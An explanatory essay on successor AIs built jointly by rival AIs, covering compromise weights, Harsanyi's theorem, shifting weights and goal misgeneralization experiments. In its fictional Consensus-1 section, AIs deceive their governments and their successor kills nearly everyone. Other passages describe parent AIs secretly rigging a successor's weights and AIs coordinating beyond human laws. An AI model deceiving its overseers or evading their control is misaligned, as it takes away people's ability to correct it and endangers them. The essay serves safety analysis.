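# Goal misgeneralization and value drift in a successor AI built jointly by rivals

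## What a jointly built successor is and how its goals can go wrong

A jointly built successor is a new AI that two or more agents, its parents, design together and then give their resources to. The parents have different goals and build the successor to avoid fighting over them. It pursues compromise goals, in which each parent's own goals count for an agreed amount, called their weight. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly on mailing lists and forums, as something that very capable AIs might do, though current systems cannot.

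The arrangement depends on the successor having the goals its parents agreed on, and that can fail even if nobody cheats. Training can produce a system with a different goal from the one its makers intended, even if they scored it correctly throughout. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A system can also leave training with the right goal and then undergo value drift, in which its goal changes as it learns, reflects or rewrites its own code. By then the parents may have given up the means of correcting it. An agent that foresees this has to consider whether merging is still worth it.

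### Why rivals might merge instead of fighting

In his essay *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander imagined a meeting of two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. One, built by humans, wants to turn the universe into paperclips. The other, built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy, wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Each has a good deal to lose by going to war. It could be destroyed. It would have to spend resources on weapons that it could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks, and a victory that weakened it could leave it vulnerable to a third party. The losing side might also destroy what they were fighting over. And if both can predict who would win, and how, there is little point in fighting.

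A peace treaty that gave each side half of the universe would avoid these losses. Alexander thought that superintelligences that trusted each other could do better. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they can replace themselves with a single, jointly designed AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This is called a value handshake. The merged AI can put each resource to its best use, without a border or trade across it, and it deals with outsiders as a single agent.

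A merger also helps rivals keep their promises. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* recalled the political scientist Jim Fearon's conclusion that there are pretty much only two reasons why rationally led states go to war when they could strike a bargain. Either they have private information, for instance about their own strength, or they cannot commit to the bargain. In an example of the commitment problem from the online debate, one country would conquer another with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nothing enforces the result, the stronger country will attack anyway after an unlucky roll, which raises the weaker country's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

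A successor that holds both sides' resources removes this problem, because neither side keeps an army it could use to break the deal. It does less to solve the problem of private information, because the parents still have to agree on the odds of a war before they can agree on the weights, and each gains by overstating its strength. Commenters on the same post disagreed about how much this matters. One expected superintelligences to simulate the war and commit in advance to accepting the result. Another suspected that agents who know too little about each other to avoid fighting might, for the same reason, fail to agree to exchange information.

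### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) applies the economics of firms to mergers between AIs. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade requires bargaining and contract enforcement, and the companies miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without ongoing agency costs. They would create a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers, and transfer all their information and assets to it. AIs that cannot merge but can modify themselves could each rewrite themselves to maximise the common function. Someone would then have to enforce and verify the change, and Dai suggested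 a trusted third party. With a new AI, the parents only need to verify its goal while they build it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Within two months, he qualified the formula in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), describing two AIs that would refuse to merge on a weighted sum. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, explained what such mergers could mean for humans. AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws to protect them. And an AI that allows humans to shut it down could apparently not merge with one that does not, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

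A contributor to *Self-modification as a game theory problem* set out the process in four steps:

1. The parents bargain about the design of the joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both parents shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

Another commenter warned that one parent might cheat at the last step by staying on while the other shuts down. Participants in the debate have proposed a safeguard for the transfer, which ensures that neither parent loses by handing over its resources. The parents can design the successor to act exactly as the first parent would if the second withholds its resources, and vice versa, and to carry out the compromise only when both have transferred their resources.

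These precautions all concern how the parents treat each other. Dai's argument requires only one inspection of the successor itself, during construction. That is enough if the parents can tell at that point what the successor's goal is, and the goal does not change afterward.

### Four ways to lose the agreement

An AI that wants paperclips (A) and an AI that wants thumbtacks (B) might agree to build a successor that gives A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If they cannot write this agreement directly into the successor, they have to train it in. They design a training objective, which is the score they use to train the successor. The training leaves the successor with some goal. The successor then acts on that goal, perhaps for a very long time, while it keeps learning and rebuilding itself.

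The score itself may be wrong. Suppose A and B count thumbtacks with a camera above the production line, and a plain tin disc looks just like a thumbtack from above. A successor that learns exactly what the score rewards will make tin discs. This is misspecification, in which the training objective fails to express what the parents agreed.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the score is right and gives credit only for real paperclips and real thumbtacks, at the agreed weights. Suppose that paperclips and thumbtacks are the only small steel goods the successor can make in the environments that A and B use for training. A successor that wants small steel goods of any kind then scores as high in training as one that wants what A and B want. After the hand-over, it discovers that staples take less steel and fills the galaxy with them. The score would have given no credit for staples,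 but the successor never had the chance to make them in training.

In value drift, the successor starts out with the right goal but later departs from it. Centuries later, it might design a faster version of itself that no longer gives thumbtacks their 0.4. Or it might reflect on what a paperclip is in a universe without paper and reach an answer that A would have rejected. Even a thorough inspection at the hand-over would have found nothing wrong with the goal.

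B might also hide an instruction in the successor that raises B's weight to 1 as soon as A has shut down. Deliberate sabotage of this kind differs from misspecification, goal misgeneralization and value drift, which can spoil the result even when both parents are entirely honest. A saboteur expects to gain, so A can look for sabotage, make it harder by watching the construction, or arrange the deal so that B gains nothing from it. These measures would not correct a camera that mistakes discs for thumbtacks, and they would not have prevented the staples, which serve neither parent.

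Accidental failures still affect trust, because they can look like cheating from outside. If an unfinished successor neglects thumbtacks in its tests, B may be unable to tell whether A tampered with it or the training went wrong, so an accident could end the negotiations.

### Why explicit goals would help, and why neural networks lack them

Much of this risk would go away if A and B each had an explicit utility function, a piece of code that takes a description of the world and returns a number. They could copy both functions into the successor, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and both read the resulting code. Training would then only have to make the successor capable, not give it goals, so it would not introduce an unintended goal such as making staples. Some risk would remain, because the functions have to fit the successor's own model of the world, in which it must still recognise a paperclip,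 and a successor that rewrites itself can also rewrite that code.

Present AI systems are neural networks, which contain no piece of code that specifies their goals. Their behaviour comes from automated training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this training as setting hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical parameters. Engineers have no lines of code to debug when something goes wrong, and any goals a network has are somewhere in those parameters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can read a list of drives from the inside of a large network, so researchers have to watch how it behaves and run experiments on it, much as psychologists do with people.

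Critics of the merger idea objected that if AIs will not have explicit utility functions, talk of AIs merging theirs is not much better than talk of humans merging theirs. Dai replied that an AI which keeps improving itself would probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit statement of its values, because this protects it against value drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. He added that even without utility functions, AIs could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values represent a compromise. A more technical suggestion from elsewhere in the debate is that an AI might isolate the part of its network that encodes its values, and two AIs could then optimise for a weighted average of the outputs of two such parts.

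The replies make the merger workable again, but they also bring back the training risk. An explicit utility function that arrives eventually doesn't help parents that have to make peace before then. Two isolated pieces of network would give A and B a score, perhaps a very good one, but a successor trained on that score can still learn to pursue staples.

Dai had said that humans cannot build a successor with compromise values and hand it control. A commenter answered that parents more or less do this, only with more "fuzziness and randomness and drift". Dai replied that humans hand over their resources to their children as late as possible, whereas his AIs would do so as soon as possible, which suggests that people do not have children mainly in order to coordinate. Someone else pointed out that the nobility often arranged marriages precisely to avoid damaging conflicts. Dai's reply is fair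 about why people have children, but it does not answer the point about fuzziness. The difference in timing also makes matters worse for the AIs, because if they give everything away at the start and then shut down, they cannot see how their successor turns out, as human parents who keep their property into old age can.

In the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant held that an agent that creates another agent always knows the new agent's goals for certain. Another replied that every known case shows the opposite, since parents have at best a hazy idea of what their children will want, and that an agent with experiences its maker did not observe is a separate agent. A participant countered that an AI could build its successor inside a simulated environment and examine its workings in detail, though some uncertainty would remain, especially where it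 could not prove theorems about the successor's behaviour. A trained network falls between these positions. Its makers can copy it, pause it and test it as no one can test a child, but they still shape its goals from outside and have to infer what those goals are.

### Consensus-1, a fictional case

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a merger of this kind in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. By 2029 the United States and China have each armed themselves with the help of a superintelligence. As a way out, the two AIs propose replacing themselves with a "consensus" successor that would want both countries to succeed and flourish. The AIs of both nations design it and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, the United States then replaces the old AI on all its chips with the new one, Consensus-1, and China does much the same.

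Consensus-1 is a real compromise between the two AIs' own goals, but the humans don't realize that these are not the goals of either government. It inherits the distorted values of both parents, has no rival left, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone. From the humans' point of view this is sabotage, because the two AIs deceived them about what they were building. The plan works as the AIs intended, since their successor learns the goals they gave it and keeps them.

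In the story, Agent-4 designed its successor, the American AI Agent-5, as something between a neural network and a conventional program. Many of Agent-5's parameters are rewritten as readable code, so the parents may start with something closer to explicit goals than any present system has. The Chinese AI is in a weaker position. In early 2028 it is only mildly superhuman, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. Unless the Chinese AI has caught up by 2029, it has to check a joint design that may include contributions from Agent-5 that it does not understand.

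Even on the American side, the goals are less settled than the word "compromise" implies. Agent-4's goals were a jumble of competing drives, and it still had a lot of philosophy to do to work out what they amounted to. It therefore gave Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, rather than trying to write out its own goals, and left the rest for later.

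## How a compromise objective is written and why its weights may move

Before A and B can train a successor on their agreement, they have to turn it into a formula that scores every possible outcome. Dai proposed a weighted sum, which multiplies each parent's utility by its weight and adds the results. The best-known argument for this formula is much older and comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that if a society respects its members' preferences and chooses rationally under risk, it has to rank its options by a weighted sum of their utilities. His theorem applies to mergers if we treat the two parents as the members and the successor as the society.

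### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that A, B and the successor all follow expected utility theory. An agent follows the theory if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms behind the theory. The agent can compare any two lotteries. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that it decides the agent's choice however unlikely it is. Under the fourth axiom, Independence, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

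One more assumption, the Pareto condition, links the successor's preferences to those of its parents. If both parents are indifferent between two lotteries, the successor is too. If one parent prefers a lottery and the other is indifferent, the successor prefers it. Together, these assumptions imply that the successor's utility is a weighted sum of the parents' utilities, plus a constant that does not affect its choices.

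Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses little more than a coin toss. Each parent's utility runs from 0, for its worst outcome, to 1, for its best. The successor's utility is 0 when both parents get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. Let w be the successor's utility when A gets its best outcome and B its worst, and let v be its utility in the reverse case. For any outcome, let a be its utility to A and b its utility to B.

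1. Compare two coin flips. In one, heads brings this outcome and tails brings both parents their worst. In the other, heads brings A an outcome worth a while B gets its worst, and tails brings B an outcome worth b while A gets its worst.
2. A has an even chance of a and an even chance of 0 in both flips, and B has an even chance of b and an even chance of 0. Both are indifferent, so the successor is too. The original outcome is therefore worth as much to the successor as the two one-sided outcomes added together.
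3. A utility of a means that A is indifferent between the outcome and a lottery that brings its best with probability a and its worst otherwise. B gets its worst either way, so the successor is again indifferent, and A's one-sided outcome is worth a × w to it. By the same reasoning, B's is worth b × v.
4. The original outcome is therefore worth aw + bv to the successor, which is a weighted sum with weights w and v.

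This proof assumes that every combination of outcomes is conceivable, including one in which both parents get all they want. More general proofs do not need this assumption. Harsanyi's theorem is not in doubt, but Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call his own proof faulty. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) identifies implicit assumptions in it that the result does not need, and offers a geometric proof instead.

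The more of the Pareto condition the parents impose, the more they learn about the weights, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the successor only has to be indifferent whenever both parents are, a weight can be negative, and the successor might destroy thumbtacks because B likes them. If the successor must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever both parents do, neither weight can be negative. The full Pareto condition makes both weights positive.

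A trained successor is very unlikely to meet the Pareto conditions exactly, but small violations need not matter much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the successor violates the conditions by no more than some small amount, its utility function lies within half that amount of a weighted sum.

But an agent can pass this test and still break the agreement. The Pareto condition rules out a successor that fills the galaxy with staples, because both parents would prefer a mixture of paperclips and thumbtacks. But it allows a successor that gives thumbtacks a weight of 0.01, since that successor still respects every preference A and B share. The theorem gives only the form of the compromise, so the parents still have to bargain over the weights.

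A and B also have to agree on a common scale for their utilities. If A multiplies all its utilities by ten, its own choices stay the same, but in a sum weighted 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, its goals now count fifteen times as much as B's instead of one and a half times. Suppose they choose a scale where 0 means getting none of the matter within reach and 1 means getting all of it.

### Why a weight of 0.6 is not a share of 60%

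Let x be the share of the matter that the successor makes into paperclips, with the rest going into thumbtacks. If A values every extra paperclip as much as the last, its utility is x, and B's is 1 − x. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which keeps rising until x = 1. A gets everything. Economists call this a corner solution, and B would never agree to it. B's outside option, meaning what it can expect if it does not merge, is a 40% chance of winning a war, less the cost of fighting. That may not be much, but it is probably better than nothing.

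The result changes if each parent values additional items less the more it already has. With square-root utilities, the successor maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the best split, moving a little matter to either side brings no gain, so 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Then x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, and A gets about 69%. Both parents now do better than they would in a war, even one without losses. A's utility is about 0.83, compared with an expected 0.6 from fighting, and B's is about 0.55, compared with 0.4. To divide the matter 60–40, they would have to set A's weight at about 0.55.

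An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible has linear utility, so the corner, where one parent gets everything, is the normal result for the agents in these stories. Which parent gets everything can also change. Suppose that after the hand-over the successor finds a way to make twice as many thumbtacks from the same matter. A unit of matter is now worth 0.8 as thumbtacks and 0.6 as paperclips, so B gets everything. A participant in the forum debate about merging objected to weighted sums because one utility function may turn out to be much easier to satisfy than the other, chance may decide which, and the parents cannot always correct for this in advance. The same participant later granted that parents with identical beliefs and unlimited reasoning power might find weights they could both accept.

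A and B could try to avoid giving all the matter to one parent by using a formula that rewards balance, such as the sum of the square roots of their two utilities. The successor would then divide the matter, but Harsanyi's theorem implies that it must sometimes reject an option both parents prefer. Suppose a gamble yields 10% more matter but gives all of it to one parent, chosen by a fair coin. With linear utilities, each parent expects 0.55 from the gamble and 0.5 from an even split, so both would take the gamble. The successor scores the gamble at about 1.05 and the even split at about 1.41, so it declines the gamble.

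### Drawing the weights by lottery

Another repair, proposed in the same debate, keeps the weighted sum but chooses the weights at random. The parents bargain over a probability distribution for the weights, draw from it once, and build the result into the successor. With linear utilities, A and B could agree on a 60% chance that A's goals get a weight of 1 and a 40% chance that B's do. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, the same as each would get from a 60–40 split.

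They need the lottery because no fixed weights single out that split. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post, gives a result close to Harsanyi's without assuming that the successor has a utility function. If the set of available policies is convex, which it is when the parents can randomise between policies, any policy that they cannot improve on for both of them maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A 60–40 split is such a policy, but only equal weights make it optimal, and they give every other split the same score, so a successor with those weights would have no reason to prefer 60–40 to giving B everything.

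Dai's example from 2008 concerns goals that no split can satisfy. One AI has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same kind of goal for thumbtacks (staples in the original). At most one can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half each. Suppose a joint successor could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.95 and the thumbtack target with probability 0.94. With equal weights it would always pursue paperclips, so the thumbtack AI, which wants something close to an even chance of getting its way, would refuse to merge. But an agent that maximises expected utility can never rate a coin flip between two plans above both plans, because the value of the flip is the average of theirs.

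The example does not require Dai's conclusion that two rational AIs might only be able to merge into an agent that standard decision theory counts as irrational. As a reader replied, the AIs can hand over their power, flip a coin that they both trust, and then build a successor that maximises whichever utility function won. That successor satisfies standard decision theory because the flip happens before it starts choosing. The coin can also be biased. Another reader suggested that the odds a parent will accept should depend on its chances in a war, so a 60–40 coin might work with the odds in the running example. The example does suggest that the merger as a whole can violate Independence, an axiom that some critics of Harsanyi reject, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note.

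The parents have to transfer their resources before the draw, or the loser could still attack. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) models two players who build a machine to act for both of them, and puts the randomness inside the machine. The machine generates a random seed by its first action, uses the seed to choose between policies, and never changes that choice. A cruder scheme would let the lottery decide which parent survives. In all of these arrangements, one parent may end up with no weight, and both have to accept that risk beforehand.

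### When the parents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries use probabilities that everyone agrees on. Rivals with different histories may well disagree about the probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that his theorems do not extend from risk to uncertainty in the ordinary sense. In general, a society cannot both respect every unanimous preference held before the uncertainty is resolved and apply a standard decision rule of its own to the outcomes.

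*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a machine that serves several principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts. In its example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

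A robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot gives her the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, the robot always gives the cake to Bob, and between those values it always cuts the cake in half. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but even if it breaks the tie by colour, one principal expects at most 20.

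A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities at every step, with weights that change as the machine makes observations. Each principal's current weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability the principal assigned to everything the machine has observed so far.

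Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks it 80% likely that a certain moon contains iron, while B thinks it 20% likely. If the successor finds iron, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling them to add up to 1. If it finds no iron, A's weight becomes 0.2 and B's becomes 0.8. At the start, each parent therefore expects its own weight to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, more than the 0.5 it starts with, so both can be glad to sign. A few findings of iron would give A nearly all the weight, which rises to 0.94 after a second independent finding of the same kind and 0.98 after a third.

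The proof treats the starting weights as if they were the probabilities a single client assigns to two worlds it might live in. In one, A's beliefs are correct and only A's utility counts; in the other, the same is true of B. A policy that is best for this client is also Pareto-optimal for A and B. The client updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, so they shift towards the world in which the observations were more likely. If A and B have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights do not change and Harsanyi's fixed sum is a special case.

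The theorem also requires the successor to use each parent's own beliefs, updated on what it has seen, to judge how well an action serves that parent. This is odd, because the successor may understand the world far better than either parent did. A and B could instead tell it to keep the weights fixed and rely on its own judgement. In the cake example, Alice and Bob would both reject that at the outset, because each expects to win the bet. An outsider might reply that they agree to the bet for opposite reasons and that at least one of them is badly mistaken.

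The force of this reply depends on an assumption that Critch and Russell call critical, which is that the principals know each other's beliefs when they build the machine and still don't wish to change their own. An AI that took a rival's disagreement as evidence would already have moved towards the rival's view, leaving less to bet on. How far the weights move therefore depends on how much the parent AIs still disagree after discussing their beliefs. That's hard to predict for two superintelligences. They could share far more evidence than people can, but they might also have learned from different data in ways that neither could fully explain to the other. One participant in the forum debate doubted that the result would bind AIs at all, expecting them to adopt decision procedures "closed under" merging, meaning that agents using such a procedure merge into another agent that uses it.

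Critch and Russell add that a contract of this kind is only useful if the principals are willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. Two nations might not be, and Critch and Russell leave to future work the cases in which the principals keep some control of the system. Parents that have shut down cannot refuse to honor a lost bet, so the full hand-over makes these bets easier to enforce, though it also makes accidents very hard to correct.

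### When one parent is more patient

A and B could agree about every fact and still differ in how much they care about the future. An agent's discount factor is the number it multiplies a payoff's value by for each period of waiting. Suppose A's is 0.9, B's is 0.5, and the two have equal weights. The successor can deliver a payoff that both parents enjoy in full, either 1 unit at date 1 or 1.38 units at date 2.

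At date 0, the early payoff is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The late one is worth 1.38 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.73, so the successor plans to wait. If at date 1 it resets the weights to one half each and discounts from that date, the early payoff is worth 1 and the late one 1.38 × 0.70, or about 0.97. It then abandons its plan and takes the early payoff, although it has learned nothing new and neither parent has changed its preferences.

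Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is general. Whenever a weighted sum combines agents with the same utility function but different discount factors, the group is present-biased, meaning it is more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. In the published version (2015), they state that every Pareto-efficient method of combining such preferences is time-inconsistent unless it simply follows one member. They also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

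Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the impossibility depends on how consistency is defined. They call a decision maker time consistent if it still prefers tomorrow the plan it prefers today, and time invariant if it ranks future prospects by the same rule at every date. A single agent with a constant discount factor has both properties, but a group whose members have different discount factors can be time consistent without being time invariant. Jackson and Yariv had implicitly required time invariance, and without that requirement a group can keep to its plans. Millner and Heal made a similar objection to the experiment, in which subjects made one-off choices and never had to decide whether to stand by an earlier one.

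They also derived the weights that keep a plan consistent. Each member's weight at a given date must be proportional to its starting weight multiplied by its discount factor once for every period that has passed. At date 1, A and B therefore have weights in the ratio 0.45 to 0.25, or about 0.64 and 0.36. With those weights, the late payoff is worth about 1.04 at date 1 and the early one is worth 1, so the successor waits as planned.

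The drawback of consistency is that the patient parent, A, gains influence over time. A's weight is 0.76 at date 2, 0.95 at date 5 and more than 0.99 at date 10. B can accept this because it cares so little about those dates. If the successor receives one new unit of matter at each date, cannot store it, and divides it between parents with square-root utilities, B gets 50% at date 0, 24% at date 1 and 9% at date 2. B gives up later matter, which it values least, in return for more at the start than it would get under a plan that divided every date's matter equally and gave A some early compensation.

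Millner and Heal defend these moving weights with a story about twins. Impatient Ada and patient Bertha inherit a fortune, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide the remaining money equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. They think most people would find this unfair to Bertha. They find time invariance more plausible when different groups decide at different dates, as when each generation votes on how much oil to extract. A jointly built successor is closer to the twins' case, because the parties to the agreement stay the same and the hand-over is a natural date to count from.

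Resetting the weights also has a practical problem. At date 0, a successor programmed to reset them can foresee that it will drop the plan it currently prefers. If it can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to delete the reset immediately, so writing constant weights into a contract can be less safe than it looks.

### Planned shifts and value drift

With the discount factors above, A and B agreed that the successor would give B's goals a weight of 0.003 at date 10, though an inspector who found that weight might well suspect value drift. Both could calculate it at the hand-over, and if B thought the bargain a poor one, it could ask for a higher starting weight or refuse. They cannot calculate the outcome of a bet about iron in advance, but they know the rule for adjusting the weights and each has its own estimate of the odds, so each can judge what the bet is worth to it.

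Value drift follows no agreed rule, and the parents cannot specify in advance which observation or date should trigger it or how large the change should be. If drift leads the successor to neglect thumbtacks, B loses its weight and gets nothing in return, early or late. The parents can still guess how likely such a change is and value the merger less because of it.

Planned shifts in the weights can hide drift. Comparing the successor's present weights with the ones in the contract would raise false alarms about a successor that was working as designed, and might miss a damaged one whose weights happened to match. An inspector would have to recompute what the weights should be from a record of the starting weights, the discount factors, each parent's original beliefs and everything the successor has observed. Keeping both parents' world models readable for as long as inspectors need them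 could be difficult.

The training objective also has to include the rule for moving the weights. If A and B agree that the weights should follow the evidence, but score the successor in training by a sum with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the objective doesn't match their agreement. It is misspecified even if the score counts every paperclip and thumbtack correctly.

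## How training on a compromise can instil a different goal

Goal misgeneralization can still occur even if A and B's score matches the agreement exactly, because the successor may learn a different goal that earns the same score in training, as it did in the staples example.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

The usual definition of goal misgeneralization comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its makers rewarded.

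To make "appears to pursue a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the system takes through the environment. The system might be an agent with some goal R, or it might be a device, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. If η(R) is the prior probability of each goal, the agent explanation gives the path a probability of

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The device explanation averages over possible rules in the same way. A system's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and its paths there are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. Bayes' rule then gives the odds on which goal it is pursuing.

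Langosco and colleagues checked this on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. Nobody can do this calculation in large environments, so researchers usually guess a goal that would explain the behaviour and then test the guess.

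*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of the term that covers any learning system. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one. The system doesn't need to represent that goal internally.

By this test, a successor that stops making thumbtacks because the machines in a new factory confuse it has lost a capability. If a successor could easily make thumbtacks but puts all the steel into paperclips, its goal has misgeneralized. B gets no thumbtacks in either case, but only the second successor uses its full skill to turn B's share of the steel into paperclips.

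### Coins, keys and a misleading guide

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2022. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin.

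Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Training on a single reward had given the actor and the critic different wrong goals.

In another of their games, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. It earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. The agent had come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and it went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

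Shah and colleagues found a further case in an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the agent. Shah and colleagues replaced it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner anyway, receiving repeated penalties and scoring far worse than random movement would have. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When they instead turned its view upside down, it only got stuck, which lowered its score much less.

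Most of these cases come from environments that researchers designed to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples give little information about how likely the failure is in practice. However, researchers did not set up the training with the spheres to produce it.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, a 2026 paper on position bias, describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but the model learned to choose answers by position. The paper also cites 2023 work in which models given only examples with the answer A wrote reasoning that justified A and never mentioned the pattern. Asking a successor to explain its choices may therefore not reveal what it has learned.

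### Only conflicts teach the weights

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues consider a compromise between two parties, but their reasoning carries over to one. Suppose the successor has to choose between an option that gains A an amount a and one that gains B an amount b. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the compromise sides with A when wa > (1 − w)b, which is the same as

w > b/(a + b).

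When both parents prefer the same option, that option is right under any pair of positive weights, so these cases can't be used to infer w, the weight on A. A conflict with equal stakes that is settled in A's favour shows only that w is above 0.5. If B has twice as much at stake and the conflict is settled in B's favour, w must be below 2/3. To place w between 0.59 and 0.61, A and B would need conflicts in which B's stake is about 1.44 and 1.56 times A's. Mistakes in such close cases barely lower the score. If w is 0.6 and the successor wrongly sides with A when B's stake is 1.56 times as large, the weighted sum falls by only 0.4 × 1.56 − 0.6 = 0.024 of A's stake, though B loses everything it had at stake.

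Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that learns from Alice's past bookings how to choose flights for her. Alice strongly dislikes stops, and she also dislikes high prices and night flights. In both bookings in the training data, she took the only non-stop flight. Her dislike of stops settled both choices, so the assistant can't tell from them how she feels about price or night flights. Weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night explain her choices, but so do weights of +1, −5 and +2. An assistant that learns the second set books an expensive night flight, the worst on the list.

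A successor that earns 0.6 for each unit of A's utility and 0.4 for each unit of B's could infer those weights from its score without any conflict between the two, but training doesn't have to make it act on them. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Shields had never earned them reward, so their rewards already contained the information that shields were only a means. Langosco and colleagues also warn that an actor can go wrong even if its critic has learned the true values.

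The size of the danger depends on how rare conflicts are in training. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training episodes involve conflict, and that the compromise favours A in 30 of them and B in 20. A successor that learned only A's goal matches the compromise in the 950 episodes without conflict and the 30 that favour A, or 98% of the total. Now suppose that half of all decisions after the hand-over involve conflict, divided in the same proportions. The successor wrongly favours A over B whenever the compromise would favour B, which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all decisions.

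| What the successor learned | Agreement in training | Later errors at A's expense | Later errors at B's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compromise | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A's goal only | 98% | 0% | 20% |
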